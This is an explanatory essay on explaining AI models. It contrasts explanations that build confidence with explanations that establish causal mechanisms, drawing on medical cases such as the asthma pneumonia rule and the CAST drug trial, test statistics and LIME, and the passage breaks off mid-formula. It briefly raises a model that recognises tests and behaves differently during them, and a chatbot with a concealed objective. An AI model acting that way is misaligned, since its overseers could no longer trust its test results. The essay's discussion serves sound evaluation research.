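# Explanations that give confidence in an AI model and explanations that establish its causal mechanisms

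## What an explanation of a model can show

Most AI models in use today are built with machine learning. Engineers choose a general form for the model, such as a neural network, and a training procedure adjusts its numerical parameters until the outputs fit a large set of examples. The engineers can inspect every parameter afterwards, but there may be billions, and inspecting them does not reveal why the model rejected a loan application or flagged a scan. Researchers in explainable AI, or interpretability, try to explain such outputs. Some of their explanations give people grounds to rely on a model, and others establish which internal processes cause its outputs. An explanation can do one of these well and the other badly.

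Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine at Stanford, distinguishes three kinds of explanation in *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). The first is the engineer's explanation of how a model works, the second is the causal explanation of why an input yielded an output, and the third is the explanation that makes people willing to use the model. A calculator that doctors use for heart disease has all three. It takes nine facts about a patient, including age, cholesterol, blood pressure and smoking history, and returns the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. The engineer's explanation is short because the calculator only multiplies and adds. The causal explanation is that cholesterol and blood pressure contribute to heart attacks. Doctors trust the result because they can act on it, for example by prescribing a drug that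 lowers cholesterol.

Shah also gives an example where the difference between these kinds of explanation matters. A model that predicted deaths in hospital relied heavily on whether a priest had visited and whether the next of kin had taken over giving consent. Doctors who learn this may lose faith in the model, since a priest's visit doesn't cause death. Shah thinks dropping the model would be a mistake, and often points out that doctors prescribe many drugs without fully knowing how they work. At that stage the doctor has to call the family, and for that it is enough to know that nine of the model's last ten such predictions were right.

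The article describes factors in the middle category, such as the priest's visit, as having no causal relationship to the model's output. Taken literally, this is wrong. Deleting the visit from the patient's record should lower the predicted risk, so the visit is a cause of the output, though not of the death. This distinction is easy to miss with the heart calculator because cholesterol raises both the score and the patient's actual risk. In most models, however, some inputs affect the output without affecting the outcome being predicted.

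### Confidence, plausibility and faithfulness

Confidence here means the willingness of a person or institution to rely on a model. (Engineers also use the word for the probability a model assigns to its own answer.) People can have confidence for good or bad reasons, and *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) proposes a way to tell which. The paper uses the word "trust" and starts from a "contract", which is whatever the user relies on the model to do, such as predict correctly or not discriminate by race. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. Trust is warranted if this ability causes the trust.

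Jacovi and Miller's example of unwarranted trust is a user won over by a polished interface. Polish does correlate with model quality, because well-funded teams tend to build both good interfaces and good models. But the user would trust the model just as much if someone degraded its predictions and left the interface unchanged, so the trust is unwarranted even when the model is excellent. To test for this, Jacovi and Miller propose measuring people's trust, making the model worse or better, and measuring their trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted.

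Warranted confidence in a model requires evidence that it will do what people rely on it to do. The evidence can come from the model's reasoning, as when patients trust a doctor who cites respectable studies, or from its record, as when they trust a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. The reasoning is useful evidence only to users who understand the model's actual reasoning and have some idea of what good reasoning on the task looks like. A layperson can follow every branch of a small decision tree for a specialist medical question and still be unable to judge whether the tree's reasoning is good. The model's record is useful only if past cases resemble future ones.

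An explanation can increase warranted confidence in a model without changing the model. Jacovi and Miller imagine a model that answers a yes-or-no question correctly half the time, no better than chance. If an explanation reveals that its errors fall mostly on certain groups of people, its overall accuracy is still 50%, but users now know for which groups to believe it.

All this assumes that the explanation is accurate, which people cannot easily check. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use two terms that have since become standard. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. A text generator trained on human-written explanations and attached to a model will produce plausible reasons that may have nothing to do with the model's computation.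 Its explanations are post hoc, meaning that a separate procedure produces them after the output. In Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes a plausible but unfaithful explanation for an accurate account of how the model reached it.

Useful explanations can be unfaithful too. Jacovi and Goldberg invent a system that highlights the words supposedly behind each output. It highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users find highlighted words more convincing than highlighted punctuation, so they accept the right answers, reject the wrong ones and do better at their task. Yet every highlight is false as an account of how the model works. By Jacovi and Miller's test, these users even have warranted confidence, because if the model got worse, the system would highlight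 more punctuation and users would trust the model less. The example is artificial, but it shows that evidence that an explanation helps its users is not evidence that it is faithful.

Asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot establish that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg note that people who could judge this would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so critics can always find an input on which it fails. It is more sensible to ask whether the explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or range of inputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) applies the same graded notion to language models and also requires that a check on an explanation be capable of refuting it. In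 practice, this means deriving predictions from the explanation and testing them by changing something in the model or its input.

### Causes and mechanisms

The demand for such experiments has a philosophical basis in the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation, on which *X* causes *Y* if an intervention that changes *X* would change *Y*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* compares this account with its rivals. A barometer shows why the definition needs the word "intervention". Low air pressure both moves the needle and brings the storm, so the needle's position predicts storms well, but turning the needle by hand does not change the weather. If *X* is the barometer reading and *Y* is a storm, then in the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the probability of a storm given an observed reading, *P*(*Y* | *X* = *x*), differs from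 the plain probability of a storm, *P*(*Y*), while the probability given that someone has set the reading, *P*(*Y* | do(*X* = *x*)), equals *P*(*Y*).

An intervention on *X*, in this sense, must be the only thing that sets the value of *X*. It must not affect *Y* by a route that bypasses *X*, as happens when patients recover because a doctor handed them a pill and not because of the drug in it. It must also not share a cause with *Y*, and it must leave the other causes of *Y* unchanged.

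Observation without intervention can leave a causal question open no matter how much data there is. The encyclopedia illustrates this with equations, adapted here with numbers in place of letters. Suppose *Y* = 2*X* + *U* and *Z* = *X* + 3*Y* + *V*, where *U* and *V* are unmeasured influences. Substituting for *Y* gives *Z* = 7*X* + *W*, where *W* = 3*U* + *V*. Someone who only observes *X*, *Y* and *Z* cannot tell whether *Z* depends on *Y* or on *X* alone, because both equations for *Z* imply the same correlations. But raising *Y* by one unit while holding *X* fixed would increase *Z* by three if the first equation describes the mechanism, and would not change *Z* if the second does.

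Knowing a mechanism takes more than knowing a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal definition that most philosophers of science now accept, in which a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for it. In the greenhouse effect, for example, sunlight passes through the atmosphere, the warmed Earth radiates infrared, and certain gases, including carbon dioxide, absorb the infrared and hold the heat in. Someone who knows only that more carbon dioxide causes more warming knows the cause and the effect but not the parts in between. Woodward's definition is stricter. It requires that each part follow a regularity that survives interventions, and that one part can be changed without changing how the others behave, so that anyone who has the description can work out what the whole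 would do after a change.

A mechanism is what produces a particular behaviour, so the behaviour has to be named before the search begins. In an AI model, the mechanism of a behaviour is the set of interacting internal parts that together produce it. Which parts are worth citing depends on what the person asking wants to change. *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* (Yao, 2021) makes this point, building on Woodward. An answer to why a model labelled an image as it did may cite features of the image, from which the asker can learn how to get a different label for similar images, or the mix of labels in the training data, which bears on how the model would classify after training on a different dataset.

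An explanation may also be about something outside the model. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, suggests asking what an explanation explains and what it uses to explain it. People who want to understand a model ask about the model itself or the function it computes. They can also use a model as an instrument for understanding the world, and then their question is about the data or the system the data came from. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, note that most explanation techniques address a model's inner processes, though researchers sometimes use them to look for structure in the data. Below, "mechanism" means a mechanism in the model unless the text specifies one in the world.

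### The asthma rule

A case from medicine shows what happens when someone reads an accurate account of a model as an account of the world. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could help decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital and which to treat at home. Neural networks predicted deaths best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method that adds up weighted inputs. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died as riskier than a random patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.) Another method produced rules that people could read, and one of them was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma are less likely to die.

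The rule was true of the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A model that used this pattern to choose whom to send home would have endangered asthmatics. The project's researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthma patients. They still rejected the networks because nobody could tell what other patterns the networks had learned. Perhaps pregnant women had also received aggressive care and so appeared to be at low risk. The researchers instead used logistic regression, in which they could see the weight on asthma and change it.

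Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients of whom 1,542 had died. They used a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions, which has the form

*g*(*E*[*y*]) = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ).

Here *E*[*y*] is the predicted probability of death and *g* is a fixed rescaling. Each *f*ⱼ is a curve for one of the 46 facts recorded about a patient, and each *f*ᵢⱼ is a small heat map for a pair of them, of which the model used ten. The model only adds these 56 terms, so a doctor can read exactly what each one contributes from its graph. It was also slightly more accurate than logistic regression on the same data, with an AUC of 0.857 against 0.843. The asthma effect appeared again, but this time the researchers could set its graph to zero or redraw it by hand. They also found that chronic lung disease and a history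 of chest pain appeared to protect patients, probably for similar reasons.

The asthma graph is a faithful explanation of the model because it is part of the model. Changing "no asthma" to "asthma" in a patient's record lowers the risk score by the amount shown. But the graph is false as a medical claim, because asthma doesn't protect anyone from pneumonia. Asthma is linked to survival because asthmatics receive intensive care. In Woodward's terms, the link holds as long as doctors treat asthmatics as an emergency, but it breaks under the intervention the model was supposed to guide, which was keeping low-risk patients out of hospital.

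Ordinary testing would not have caught this. The patients in the test set had received the same care, so the asthma pattern improved the model's score. Caruana (2022) observes in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that whether the pattern counts as an error depends on how the model is used. The model is good for a health insurer, which wants to know who will die under the care patients actually get, but it needs repair before it guides treatment. Jacovi and Miller would say that the two uses involve different contracts, and that confidence in the same model can be warranted for one and not the other.

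Exposing the error took people who knew how hospitals treat asthmatics, as well as a faithful explanation. The model's graph for cancer shows a higher risk of death, and nothing in the format indicates that this graph is sound while the one for asthma reflects an accident of hospital routine.

### From the model to the world

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this limit is general. Scientists now train networks on brain scans, proteins or exchange rates, apply an explanation method, and present the result as a finding about brains, proteins or markets. Oh and Jin write this reasoning as a chain, *f* ← *h*\* ← *g*\*, in which *f* is the true function behind the phenomenon, *h*\* is the trained model that approximates it, and *g*\* is the explanation that approximates the model. Scientists check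 the first link for reliability, which is whether the model's predictions match the phenomenon's outcomes, and the second for faithfulness, which is whether the explanation matches the model. A claim about the phenomenon's structure, meaning its causal or mechanistic organisation, also requires that the model work as the phenomenon does. Neither check tests this, and Oh and Jin hold that the gap remains even when both results are perfect.

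They support this with three cases of increasing difficulty. The easiest is a real case from 2021, in which DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect a viral respiratory infection from chest X-rays. The networks did well on held-out images, but explanation methods showed that they relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of the image. The researchers confirmed this by intervention. Swapping the markers between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-rays shifted the networks' outputs much more than swapping randomly chosen patches of the same size. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, and the markers indicated which source an image came from. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance.

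Suppose the misleading feature goes along with illness in every population that anyone can test. Oh and Jin suggest that the way patients are positioned for the X-ray might be such a feature. A model that relies on positioning and a model that detects disease would then make identical predictions on all available data, and so would they on more data of the same kind. Telling them apart would take only one sick patient positioned like a healthy one. Since the available data include no such patient, researchers have to create the case by editing an image, or look for a ward where everyone is positioned alike. Either way, they need prior knowledge of disease and X-rays that neither the model nor its explanation provides.

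In the hardest case, two models match the phenomenon on every possible input, with no misleading feature involved. One uses the same internal steps as the phenomenon, and the other uses different steps. Both are perfectly reliable and can have perfectly faithful explanations. A scientist who happens to have the first model and infers that the phenomenon has the same structure would be right, but her evidence would be just as good if she had the second. Oh and Jin conclude that her belief is true by luck and is not knowledge.

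One possible reply is to build causal assumptions into the model from the start, so that it can only represent structures of the right kind. Oh and Jin accept that an explanation of such a model may describe the world correctly, but answer that the structure came from the modeller's assumptions and was not discovered through the reliability and faithfulness checks.

Reliabilism, the position that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, offers another reply. Oh and Jin take Juan Durán as its representative for machine learning. A reliabilist can say that some claims require only accurate tracking, not shared structure. Oh and Jin agree when the claim is a prediction. A doctor may believe an accurate forecast without an explanation for it, which is also Shah's position on calling the family. Oh and Jin deny only that a record of accuracy also supports a claim about the world's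 mechanism.

A scientist who has a good model and a faithful explanation of it still has only a hypothesis. The philosopher Emily Sullivan distinguishes how-actually explanations, which identify what brings a phenomenon about, from how-possibly explanations, which identify what could. *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (Sullivan, 2019) argues that the main obstacle to learning about the world from a network is a shortage of scientific evidence connecting the model to its target, rather than the network's complexity. Sullivan calls this shortage link uncertainty. On her view, as *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (Jensen, 2026) describes it, the model yields only how-possibly explanations until researchers reduce that uncertainty. Oh and Jin are slightly stricter. They think even a how-possibly claim needs outside support, such as prior theory or an available test, because without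 it a faithful explanation describes only an instrument.

Their argument seems right, but it applies only to drawing conclusions about the world from a model alone, which careful scientists already avoid by running follow-up experiments. It doesn't undermine explanations of the model itself. Oh and Jin remark that a detailed account of a network's internal circuits is more informative than a list of important inputs, but only about the network. Someone who wants to know whether a chatbot has a concealed objective is studying the network itself, so they don't need to link the explanation to anything further in the world. The difficulty is getting an explanation that is faithful enough, and knowing that it is.

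People disagree about how much of this anyone needs before relying on a model. Some say that good performance in suitable tests is enough. Shah thinks so of many models that advise doctors, but he wants the law to require a causal explanation when a model automatically denies people job interviews, bail or loans. Others say that people who use a model or are affected by its decisions are owed reasons they can examine and dispute. Some safety researchers want to know the model's causal mechanism, because a model can pass every test and still behave dangerously in a situation that nobody tested. Still others think that evidence from inside the model, even if it falls well short of establishing the full mechanism, can justify relying on the model when other evidence supports the same conclusion.

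## The view that tested performance is enough

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors may rely on a model nobody can explain, as long as proper trials have shown that it works. His reason is that medicine's causal knowledge is patchy, whereas engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know nearly all the relevant causes and can calculate with them. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium to steady patients' moods without a settled account of why it does. London thinks that in such a field a well-run trial is often better evidence than the theory behind the treatment. Doctors who reject an accurate model in favour of a simpler, less accurate one will miss more diagnoses.

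Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, describes this as an argument from consistency. Medicine accepts a drug without knowing its mechanism if trials show that it helps patients. An opaque model is like such a drug in the respects that matter, so the same kind of evidence should be enough for the model. Anyone who rejects this conclusion must either reject much of ordinary medicine or identify a relevant difference between models and drugs.

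London wants trials that compare the model with current practice and measure what happens to patients. A good score on held-out data is not enough, because a more accurate diagnosis may not lead to better treatment. London argues that regulators should then limit each model to the tasks on which it has passed, much as they approve a drug for listed conditions, and that hospitals should keep auditing it as circumstances change.

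This gives London an answer to the asthma rule. Deciding whom to send home is a different task from predicting deaths under current care, so it requires its own test. The answer is sound, but a trial that used the model to decide whom to send home might have exposed the problem only by harming patients with asthma. The graph in Caruana's later model exposed it without putting anyone at risk.

Shah also compares models with poorly understood drugs. In the Stanford HAI article, Shah says that randomised trials have convinced doctors that the drugs help, and that "judicious testing" should be enough for models too. Shah adds that people who use a weather forecast don't care how it works as long as it is correct. But a forecast is unusually easy to check, because its users find out within a day whether it was right, and acting on it doesn't change the weather. A doctor who acts on a predicted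 relapse may prevent it, and then never learn whether the prediction was right.

### What drug regulators ask about mechanisms

US drug law supports the comparison. To win approval, a company must supply substantial evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations, including studies in patients, that its drug is effective. The best of these are randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the drug. Random assignment makes the treatment an intervention in Woodward's sense, since nothing about the patients influences both who gets the drug and who recovers. Giving the other patients a placebo controls for the effect of merely taking a pill. A randomised trial can therefore establish that a drug causes recovery even if every step in between is unknown.

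Drug labels describe how a drug acts separately from its clinical studies. The current format in the eCFR, the US government's online code of federal regulations, puts the mechanism of action in section 12.1 and the clinical studies in section 14. In its training slides, the FDA, the US drug regulator, advises companies to summarise the established mechanism. Under an eCFR rule for older labels, if nobody knows how the drug acts, the label must state that the information is lacking.

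Metaxalone, a muscle relaxant, is one such drug. According to its label, which the medical website Medthority reproduces, its mechanism in humans "has not been established" but may be general depression of the central nervous system. The drug may help people with painful muscles simply by sedating them.

Evidence about mechanisms matters more when trials are impractical. The FDA's draft guidance, *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), covers individualised therapies for genetic diseases with a known biological cause. Some of these diseases are too rare to recruit enough patients for a randomised trial. Under the proposal, according to AABB's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Establishing Framework for Individualized Gene Therapies* (2026), a company must identify a specific genetic, cellular or molecular abnormality clearly connected to the disease and develop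 a therapy that targets it directly. *New Frontier*, by the law firm AGG, notes that the approval standard stays the same. Evidence that the therapy reached its target, or a comparison with the natural course of the disease, may help to meet that standard.

So regulators give weight to a mechanism when they cannot get enough evidence from trials. This is a useful precedent for people who worry about AI failures that are too rare or too dangerous to test for. But the FDA's framework still calls for clinical data, and it applies only when scientists already know the cause of the disease. Researchers studying a large neural network rarely start with that kind of knowledge.

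### A plausible mechanism that misled doctors

Asking for a mechanism in every case can do harm, because a convincing mechanism can mislead. The standard example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, and these patients are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats. Doctors reasoned that this would prevent the deaths, and many were prescribing such drugs for this purpose before the trial.

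The trial tested that reasoning. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) lists entry criteria including a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and at least six extra beats an hour. Enrolment began in June 1987 at 27 centres, according to the trial's registry record on Veeva. The investigators first gave patients the drugs openly to find out who responded, then randomly assigned the responders to a drug or a placebo.

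The investigators stopped encainide and flecainide in April 1989 because too many patients on them were dying. In the final analysis, which NEJM Journal Watch summarises, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died after an average of ten months, against 26 of 743 (3.5%) on placebo. This is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The investigators continued with a third drug, moricizine. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes how they changed the protocol to enrol patients more likely to have serious arrhythmias. They stopped that part early too, in August 1991, because of excess deaths.

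The investigators had selected patients whose extra beats were suppressed by the drugs. The first step in the expected mechanism therefore worked, but reducing extra beats did not reduce deaths. The investigators could not say what mechanism caused the extra deaths, but they didn't need to know it to stop the drugs.

CAST is strong evidence against trusting a mechanism in place of a trial, but weaker evidence against mechanisms in general, because nobody had established this one. Doctors knew that patients with extra heartbeats were more likely to die, but until CAST no one had properly tested whether suppressing the beats would prevent deaths. An explanation of an AI model that seems sensible to doctors may be no better supported than the reasoning behind these drugs, so it needs its own test.

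### Whether causal claims need a mechanism

The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed in 2007 that trials and other statistical studies are normally not enough by themselves to establish a causal claim in medicine. Their view, known as the Russo-Williamson thesis, requires evidence that a mechanism links the cause and effect, as well as evidence that the two are correlated in the right way. A correlation may come from bias or a shared cause, and knowledge of a mechanism helps to exclude these. A mechanism alone is not enough either, because another mechanism may cancel its effect. This is consistent with the lesson of CAST that a mechanism cannot replace a trial.

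Defenders of the thesis often cite Ignaz Semmelweis, who sharply reduced deaths from childbed fever in a Vienna maternity clinic in 1847 by having doctors wash their hands in a chlorine solution. Many colleagues rejected his conclusion, partly because he offered no mechanism they found credible. Their reaction supports the thesis as a description of how doctors behave. Critics draw the opposite lesson about how doctors should behave, because the colleagues were wrong and women died as a result.

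Evidence-based medicine, the leading approach to judging medical evidence, ranks evidence about mechanisms low. As Grote describes it, randomised trials are at the top of the hierarchy, and laboratory studies of mechanisms matter mainly when they help to interpret clinical observations or when no clinical evidence exists. A strict reading of the Russo-Williamson thesis implies that nobody had established that aspirin relieves pain until scientists discovered how it works in the 1970s, which is hard to believe.

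The philosopher Phyllis Illari reads the thesis more weakly. On her reading, a large, well-run trial is itself evidence that some mechanism connects the drug to the recovery, even if nobody can describe it, so a laboratory study of the mechanism's parts isn't required. This makes the thesis compatible with the aspirin example, but also weak enough that London could accept it.

The thesis also applies to only part of the AI debate. A test can directly support the claim that a model is right about 95% of patients like those tested, because that claim is not causal. The claim that patients do better when doctors use the model is causal, but a randomised trial can support it. Knowing the mechanism would help most in inferring that the result will hold in other hospitals or for other kinds of patient, because a trial doesn't show which of its conditions the result depended on.

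### What a clean test record shows

Even when conditions stay the same, the size of a test limits what it can establish. If a system fails with the same probability *p* on every trial and the trials are independent, the probability of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 3,000, this is about 0.05. A system that fails at least once in a thousand trials on average would therefore pass all 3,000 trials at most about 5% of the time, so testers who see no failures can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

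In general, *n* clean trials put the failure rate below about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, because −ln(0.05) is close to 3. Showing that a system fails less than once in a million times therefore takes about three million clean trials. A single failure among the original 3,000 would raise the upper limit from 0.1% to about 0.16%. The 95% means that a system with a failure rate of 3/*n* would fail at least once in about 95% of such tests. It is not the probability that this particular system is safe, which also depends on how likely a low failure rate was before the test.

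How low the limit needs to be depends on the use. A failure rate of 0.1% may be acceptable in a tool that reads a hundred scans a week, but in a chatbot that answers a million questions a day it would mean a thousand failures daily. A much shorter record may be enough when mistakes do little harm. Shah's example of nine correct predictions out of ten is compatible, at the same 95% level, with a true success rate as low as about 61%, which is more than enough to justify calling the family but a weak basis for withdrawing treatment.

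All this assumes that the cases in use resemble the cases in the test. Suppose a system always fails on a type of case that makes up one in 10,000 of the cases available to the testers. A random test of 3,000 cases has a 74% chance of including none of that type. If the system is then used where one case in ten is of that type, it will fail at least 10% of the time, even if it made no errors in the test.

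Grote thinks the relevant difference between models and drugs is how well their test results carry over to new settings. A drug's average effect often holds for ordinary patients if the trial included people like them, although philosophers dispute how far. A model may do much worse in another hospital in the same city because the staff use different cameras or label their data differently. Grote cites a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed expert ophthalmologists during its development, but could not grade many of the images from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor.

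Grote's point weakens the comparison with drugs, but it doesn't show that explanations would solve the problem. Grote accepts that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance in new settings. A trial in a Thai hospital revealed the lighting there, which an explanation of the eye-disease model would not have done. London can reply that hospitals should test models locally and keep testing them, which is reasonable for hospitals with enough patients and staff.

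The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the 3,000 trials are 30 scans from each of 100 patients, and the system either works for a patient or doesn't, there are only 100 independent trials. If none fail, the failure rate for new patients is below about 3%, not 0.1%. The same problem arises when testers give a language model many rewordings of one question.

Finally, the system must behave the same way in tests as in use. A pill has the same chemistry inside and outside a trial, but a model that can recognise a test might behave differently during it. If it did, its test results would not put an upper limit on its failure rate in use, however many tests it passed.

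### Evidence from outside the model

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, also defend reliance on opaque models, but they ask for more than a record of correct outputs. They first argue that explanations cannot solve the problem of opacity. To explain an opaque model, engineers build a second program, which might show that the size, shape and colour of a mole led the model to diagnose melanoma. A doctor needs some reason to believe that the second program describes the model correctly. But the doctor cannot inspect the second program's workings either, and it may leave out variables that mattered. Using a third program to explain the second would raise the same problem.

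This is a good argument against taking a heat map at face value, but it proves less than Durán and Jongsma suggest. Some models, such as Caruana's pneumonia model, need no second program to explain them because the graphs that explain the model are the model itself. When *P* is a separate program, researchers can test it by changing the inputs it cites and observing what *A* does. If tests can justify believing an opaque *A*, they can also justify believing an opaque *P*.

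Durán and Jongsma's alternative is computational reliabilism, which applies reliabilism to the outputs of computer systems. Their example is a system that calculates chemotherapy doses. Medical staff may believe a dose is right because the system usually gives trustworthy results, even though nobody can follow the calculation. Durán and Jongsma take over four indicators of reliability from earlier work on computer simulations:

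- verification and validation, which compare the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data
- robustness analysis, which investigates whether a result reflects core features of the model or is an artefact of it
- a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations
- expert knowledge

They add that transparency can contribute to reliability. At one point they call it necessary but not sufficient, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that computational reliabilism does not require transparency.

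*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) gives an example of why accuracy is not enough. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 ID photos to distinguish criminals from non-criminals. Its AUC was 0.954. (Durán treats this as classifying about 95% of faces correctly, which is not what AUC measures.) To check that the network had not merely memorised the photos, Wu and Zhang retrained it with random labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%. Durán says the original network was unreliable, even though it looked reliable by most technical standards, because what counts as criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network's categories had little connection to any accepted science. In Durán's version of computational reliabilism, a reliable model must also fit established knowledge and survive scrutiny by other researchers.

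A defender of testing alone could reply that Wu and Zhang just tested badly. Durán also doubts that the accuracy would hold on larger and more varied sets of photos. But more photos would not fix the labels, which recorded who had a conviction or was wanted by the authorities, not who had committed a crime. Testers have to know what the labels mean before they can interpret a score, and they can't learn that from the score or by examining the inside of the network.

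The extra requirements make computational reliabilism more credible but harder to apply. Durán does not settle how to weigh conflicting indicators. Grote complains that the 2021 version sets no minimum accuracy for a medical model, and regards it more as a promising research programme than as a finished theory.

Some AI researchers also prefer external evidence. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed et al., 2026), a position paper with nearly fifty authors, proposes that scientific communities develop protocols for certifying the performance of AI systems instead of attempting post hoc explanations. Researchers would still do technical work on the inside of models, but would not present the results as explanations of real-world phenomena.

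### Explanation as a means to other ends

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan questions whether opacity is the right problem to work on. Krishnan first argues that "interpretable" and similar words lack a precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can determine whether a technical method achieves interpretability. Krishnan also argues that people usually want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as justified decisions or an end to discrimination. Because there may be other ways to achieve these aims, someone who insists on interpretability mistakes one possible solution for the problem.

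The first argument is somewhat weaker now that researchers have defined narrower terms, such as faithfulness, that they can test. The second is stronger. A bank that wants to know whether its model treats men and women differently can compare the model's decisions and errors for the two groups without looking inside the model. But the bank has to know which groups to compare, and the researchers in the 1990s pneumonia project feared patterns that nobody had thought to look for.

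Krishnan also denies that a causal account of a network's output would justify the output. Krishnan compares giving such an account to explaining an answer by describing how one's neurons are firing (quoted in Pedeferri 2021, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute). This is a fair objection to offering a causal account to someone who wants reasons. It has less force if the aim is to predict what the network will do in a new situation, because knowing the causal process could help. Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept of interpretability.

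### Where defenders of testing ask for more

Durán and Jongsma hold that a reliable output can justify a belief without justifying an action. Suppose a reliable model predicts that a premature baby is at increased risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. One cautious doctor might give antibiotics at once, while another might wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. The model's accuracy cannot determine which doctor is right. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) includes this limit in its definition of computational reliabilism. Under that definition, a model's reliability gives people reasons to consider its output when they decide what to do, but these reasons are defeasible, meaning that other considerations can override them.

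The case for testing is therefore strongest where a person makes the final decision. Blackman's 2025 review of the arguments about medical AI similarly finds a compelling case against autonomous black boxes, but not against every medical model that lacks an explanation. Shah's exception, that the law should require a causal explanation for automated refusals, is meant to ensure that these decisions are fair. A good record of predicting defaults may show that a lender's model is accurate on average, but a rejected applicant can't learn from it whether the model relied on her postcode or on a mistake in her file that she could have corrected.

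## The view that users should be given reasons

People who hold this view think that a rejected loan applicant and the loan officer who has to defend the decision should both get reasons they can check. The best-known evidence that reasons help comes from *Why Should I Trust You?*, in which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) used photographs of huskies and wolves to test LIME, a method of explaining individual outputs from any model. They trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier answered "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

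They then showed ten of the classifier's answers to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight answers were right, but the classifier had called a husky in snow a wolf, and a wolf without snow a husky. Ten of the students trusted it to work in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. Then the students saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the patches that had counted towards each answer. Only three students still trusted the classifier, and 25 mentioned snow.

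The experiment had no control group, so some students may have thought of snow just because someone asked them twice. The classifier was also bad, so explanations that made people suspicious of every model would have produced the same fall in trust. In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues avoided this second problem by asking people to choose between two models. Both classified online posts as about atheism or Christianity. The first classified 94.0% of held-out posts correctly and the second 88.6%, but on web pages from elsewhere the first scored 57.3% and the second 69.0%. LIME showed that the first model relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. Crowd workers who compared explanations of the two models usually picked the model that did better on the web pages.

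Testing on the web pages also exposed the fault, but the explanations did so without new data and showed what to fix. Workers with no training in machine learning improved the first model by deleting words that looked irrelevant to them, each taking less than four minutes a round.

People judged by a model have a further need for reasons. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026) describes a refused loan applicant who wants to know why the lender refused, whether the decision was fair and what she could change. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether defendants will be arrested again. Staff enter its more than 130 inputs by hand. If they mistype 1% of them, about 73% of defendants will have at least one wrong input. COMPAS also ignores how serious the current crime is, and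 Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Defendants can correct mistakes, and judges can allow for missing factors, only if they know what went into the score.

### How LIME and Shapley values work

LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It starts by dividing the input into pieces that a person can recognise, such as the words in a message or patches of similar pixels in a photograph. It removes random combinations of pieces to make thousands of variants, and runs the model on each. It then looks for a simple weighted sum *g* that comes close to reproducing the model's outputs *f*, by minimising

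Σ π(*z*) [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]²

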